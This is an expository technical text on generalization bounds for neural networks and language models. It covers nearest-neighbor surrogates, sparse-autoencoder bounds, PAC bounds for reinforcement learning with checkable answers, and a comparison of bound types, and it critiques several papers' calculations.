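A bound on the disagreement between two models is useful even when neither model has a non-vacuous bound on its own error. Bazinet and colleagues reduced the same two language models to four bits per weight, and in the best cases they bounded the disagreement between the original and the smaller model at about 2%. In those cases, replacing the original with the smaller model therefore raises the error by at most about 2 percentage points.

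### Nearest neighbors in the last hidden layer

Göring and colleagues also certify the trained network itself, but their surrogate needs no separate design. The last hidden layer of a network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. A *nearest-neighbor classifier* gives a new image the most common label among the k training images whose points are closest to its own. This rule works well if the network places images with the same label close together.

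To get a bound for CIFAR-10, they divide the 50,000 training images into five folds of 10,000. For each fold, they train a network on the other 40,000 images and build a nearest-neighbor classifier from its last hidden layer. They also train the final network on all 50,000. The error of the final network is then at most the sum of three rates:

- how often the nearest-neighbor classifier is wrong,
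- how often it disagrees with the network trained on the 40,000 images,
- how often that network disagrees with the final one.

They measure the first two rates on the fold that the smaller network wasn't trained on, and the third on the standard test images without using their labels. They allow a margin for sampling error in each rate.

| Network | Data | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
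| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Small vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% |

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the reported rates for the three parts are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. These add up to only 8.7%, so they presumably exclude the margins.

The assumptions are mild. The examples must be independent, and the training procedure must be fixed in advance and stable, meaning that removing a fifth of the data changes few predictions. The main drawback is having to train six networks instead of one.

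However, the guarantee doesn't require the nearest-neighbor classifier. The network trained on 40,000 images didn't use the other 10,000, so we can measure its error on them directly. Whenever the network is wrong, the nearest-neighbor classifier is either wrong too or disagrees with it. The network's error therefore can't exceed the sum of the first two rates, and measuring it directly would give a bound at least as good.

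The nearest neighbors are more useful for explaining generalization. Göring and colleagues trained networks to read house numbers in photographs and added a penalty that pushed images with the same label apart in the hidden layers. The networks still fitted nearly all the training labels, but their test accuracy fell toward the 10% expected from random guessing. This is evidence that grouping images by label helps networks generalize, although the penalty may also have disrupted other things.

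The second setting uses only the last hidden layer of an already trained network. For ImageNet, about 40,000 validation images served as neighbors and 10,000 were used for testing. With features from ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbor classifier had a measured error of 26.5% and a bound of 28.9%. The best features, from DINOv2, gave an error of 20.9% and a bound of 23.1%. These bounds are excellent for a problem with 1,000 labels, but they are computed from held-out data and apply to the nearest-neighbor classifier instead of the network's own output layer.

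Göring and colleagues ran the same test on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs with the same labels. ResNet-50's features gave an error of 49.4% and a bound of 55.0%. Both the neighbors and the test images came from ImageNet-V2, so the bound is an ordinary guarantee for that collection. They present it as a guarantee under *distribution shift*, when new data come from a different source, but the bound for ImageNet doesn't apply to ImageNet-V2. They also attribute the wider margin, about 5.5 points instead of 2.2, to the harder setting. The sample size is enough to explain it, since ImageNet-V2 has only 10,000 images and a fifth of them, 2,000, were used for testing.

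### Sparse features in language models

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal try to explain why language models generalize without compressing their weights. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer of the model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They allow at most 64 features at a time. On a set of calibration texts, they record which features ever occur, and they call these the active pool. The bound then has four main parts:

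- the average loss when the model runs with only the features in the pool,
- the difference in loss between the original model and the version with the autoencoder,
- a penalty for texts that need features outside the pool,
- a complexity penalty for the number of possible pools of that size.

They tested GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B on 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens from a collection of web text. The loss is again in bits per token, and they averaged each prediction with a uniform guess. The bound was 14.9 bits for GPT-2, compared with 15.6 for random guessing, and 13.6 for Gemma, compared with 18.0. The complexity penalty makes up about half of each bound, 7.0 bits for GPT-2 and 6.5 for Gemma.

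That penalty is much larger than it needs to be. GPT-2's dictionary has 24,576 features, and 24,390 of them are in the pool. Choosing which 24,390 to keep is the same as choosing which 186 to leave out. The logarithm of the number of ways to do this is about 1,090, but the approximation that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use gives about 24,600. With the exact count, which also appears in their theorem, the penalty falls from 7.0 bits to 1.5 and the bound from 14.9 to 9.4. No penalty is actually necessary, because they chose the pool on separate calibration texts and it therefore does not depend on the 70,000 test sequences.

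The explanation is also weak because the pool contains more than 99% of the dictionary, which is not a small set of concepts, even though the model uses only a few features at a time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, with a margin of less than 0.1 bits. They prefer their own bound because it breaks the loss into interpretable parts.

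Both methods also require that the test texts had no influence on the model. This is hard to check for a language model trained on a large part of the web.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Companies now train language models to reason by having them attempt problems whose answers a program can check, for example by running the code the models write. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) compute bounds for this kind of training on Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights.

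The first difficulty is that the model picks tokens at random, so its accuracy on a problem is an average over a vast number of possible answers. Zhu and colleagues rewrite each random choice as a fixed rule that adds random noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the same probabilities as before. We can draw the noise in advance, independently of the model. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the weights, so the countable-class bound applies.

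The second difficulty is the size of the update to the weights. Zhu and colleagues first train a large adapter, the teacher, without limiting its size. They then train a much smaller one, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The student has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total, and they round each number to one of five levels. The update takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. The original model adds nothing to this length because it is part of the description language.

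For mathematics, the update has 7,726 bits and there are 456,285 problems, which gives a penalty of 7.7 points. Allowing for the random noise, with 64 answers per problem, raises this to 8.6 points. Measuring accuracy on a random sample of only 4,096 problems adds another 2.2 points. So with 95% confidence, the student's true accuracy is at most about 11 points below its measured accuracy. For database queries, with 2.5 million problems, this limit is about 6 points. Across the four subjects, which also include programming and general knowledge, the guaranteed accuracy is between 9 and 51 points higher than the original model's.

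These bounds apply to the student, which keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. They don't cover the teacher or problems from other sources. The theorem also assumes that the original model is independent of the problems, which is doubtful because many of them come from public datasets older than the model. If the developers trained the original model on those problems, it depends on the sample, and the guarantee no longer follows.

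The reinforcement learning also left most of the problems unused. Each training run used at most 12,800 problems (200 steps of 64 problems each). Zhu and colleagues tried three learning rates for the teacher and three for the student. Even if all six runs used different problems, they used at most 76,800, so more than 80% of the mathematics problems were effectively held out. For tests on other subjects, Zhu and colleagues use a held-out version of their theorem, in which the size of the update doesn't matter. With 4,096 unused mathematics problems, that version would give a margin of 2.4 points instead of 11.

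### Comparing the bounds

Bounds based on dimensions or on the size of the weights are still far from useful. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, calculated how many examples various such bounds would need to drop below 1 for small sigmoid networks trained on the 60,000 digits of MNIST. Their plots show values from about 10¹¹ to 10³³, and the bounds based on weight norms were generally worse than those based on the number of weights. Bazinet and colleagues calculated a norm-based bound of 3.8 × 10²¹ percent for the ResNet-18 in their experiments.

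| Bound | What it needs | Computing cost | What it certifies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial | Architecture and number of examples | Very low for an estimate, prohibitive for the exact dimension | Every network in the class | ResNet-50 on ImageNet: above 100% |
| Norm-based | Trained weights and training data | Low | The trained network | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: 3.8 × 10²¹% (measured 5.8%) |
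| PAC-Bayes | A prior fixed in advance and a network that tolerates noise | Training a noisy network and averaging over many draws | The noisy network | Small network on MNIST: 2.3% (measured 1.4%) |
| Compression | A file format fixed in advance | Compressing the network, often with more training | The compressed network, sometimes with noise | MobileNet on ImageNet: 96.5% (measured 40%) |
| Held-out | Untouched labeled examples | One run over the test set | The trained network | ResNet-50 on ImageNet: 24.5% (measured 23.9%) |

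Bounds that avoid the combinatorial dimensions do not cover the whole class equally. If uniform convergence gave a useful bound for ResNet-50, the bound would hold for every setting of the weights, so someone could retrain the network from different starting weights and rely on the same number. A compression bound would still be valid for the retrained network, but it would be useful only if that network also compressed well. A held-out bound for the old network would not apply to the new one, so we would have to test the new one separately.
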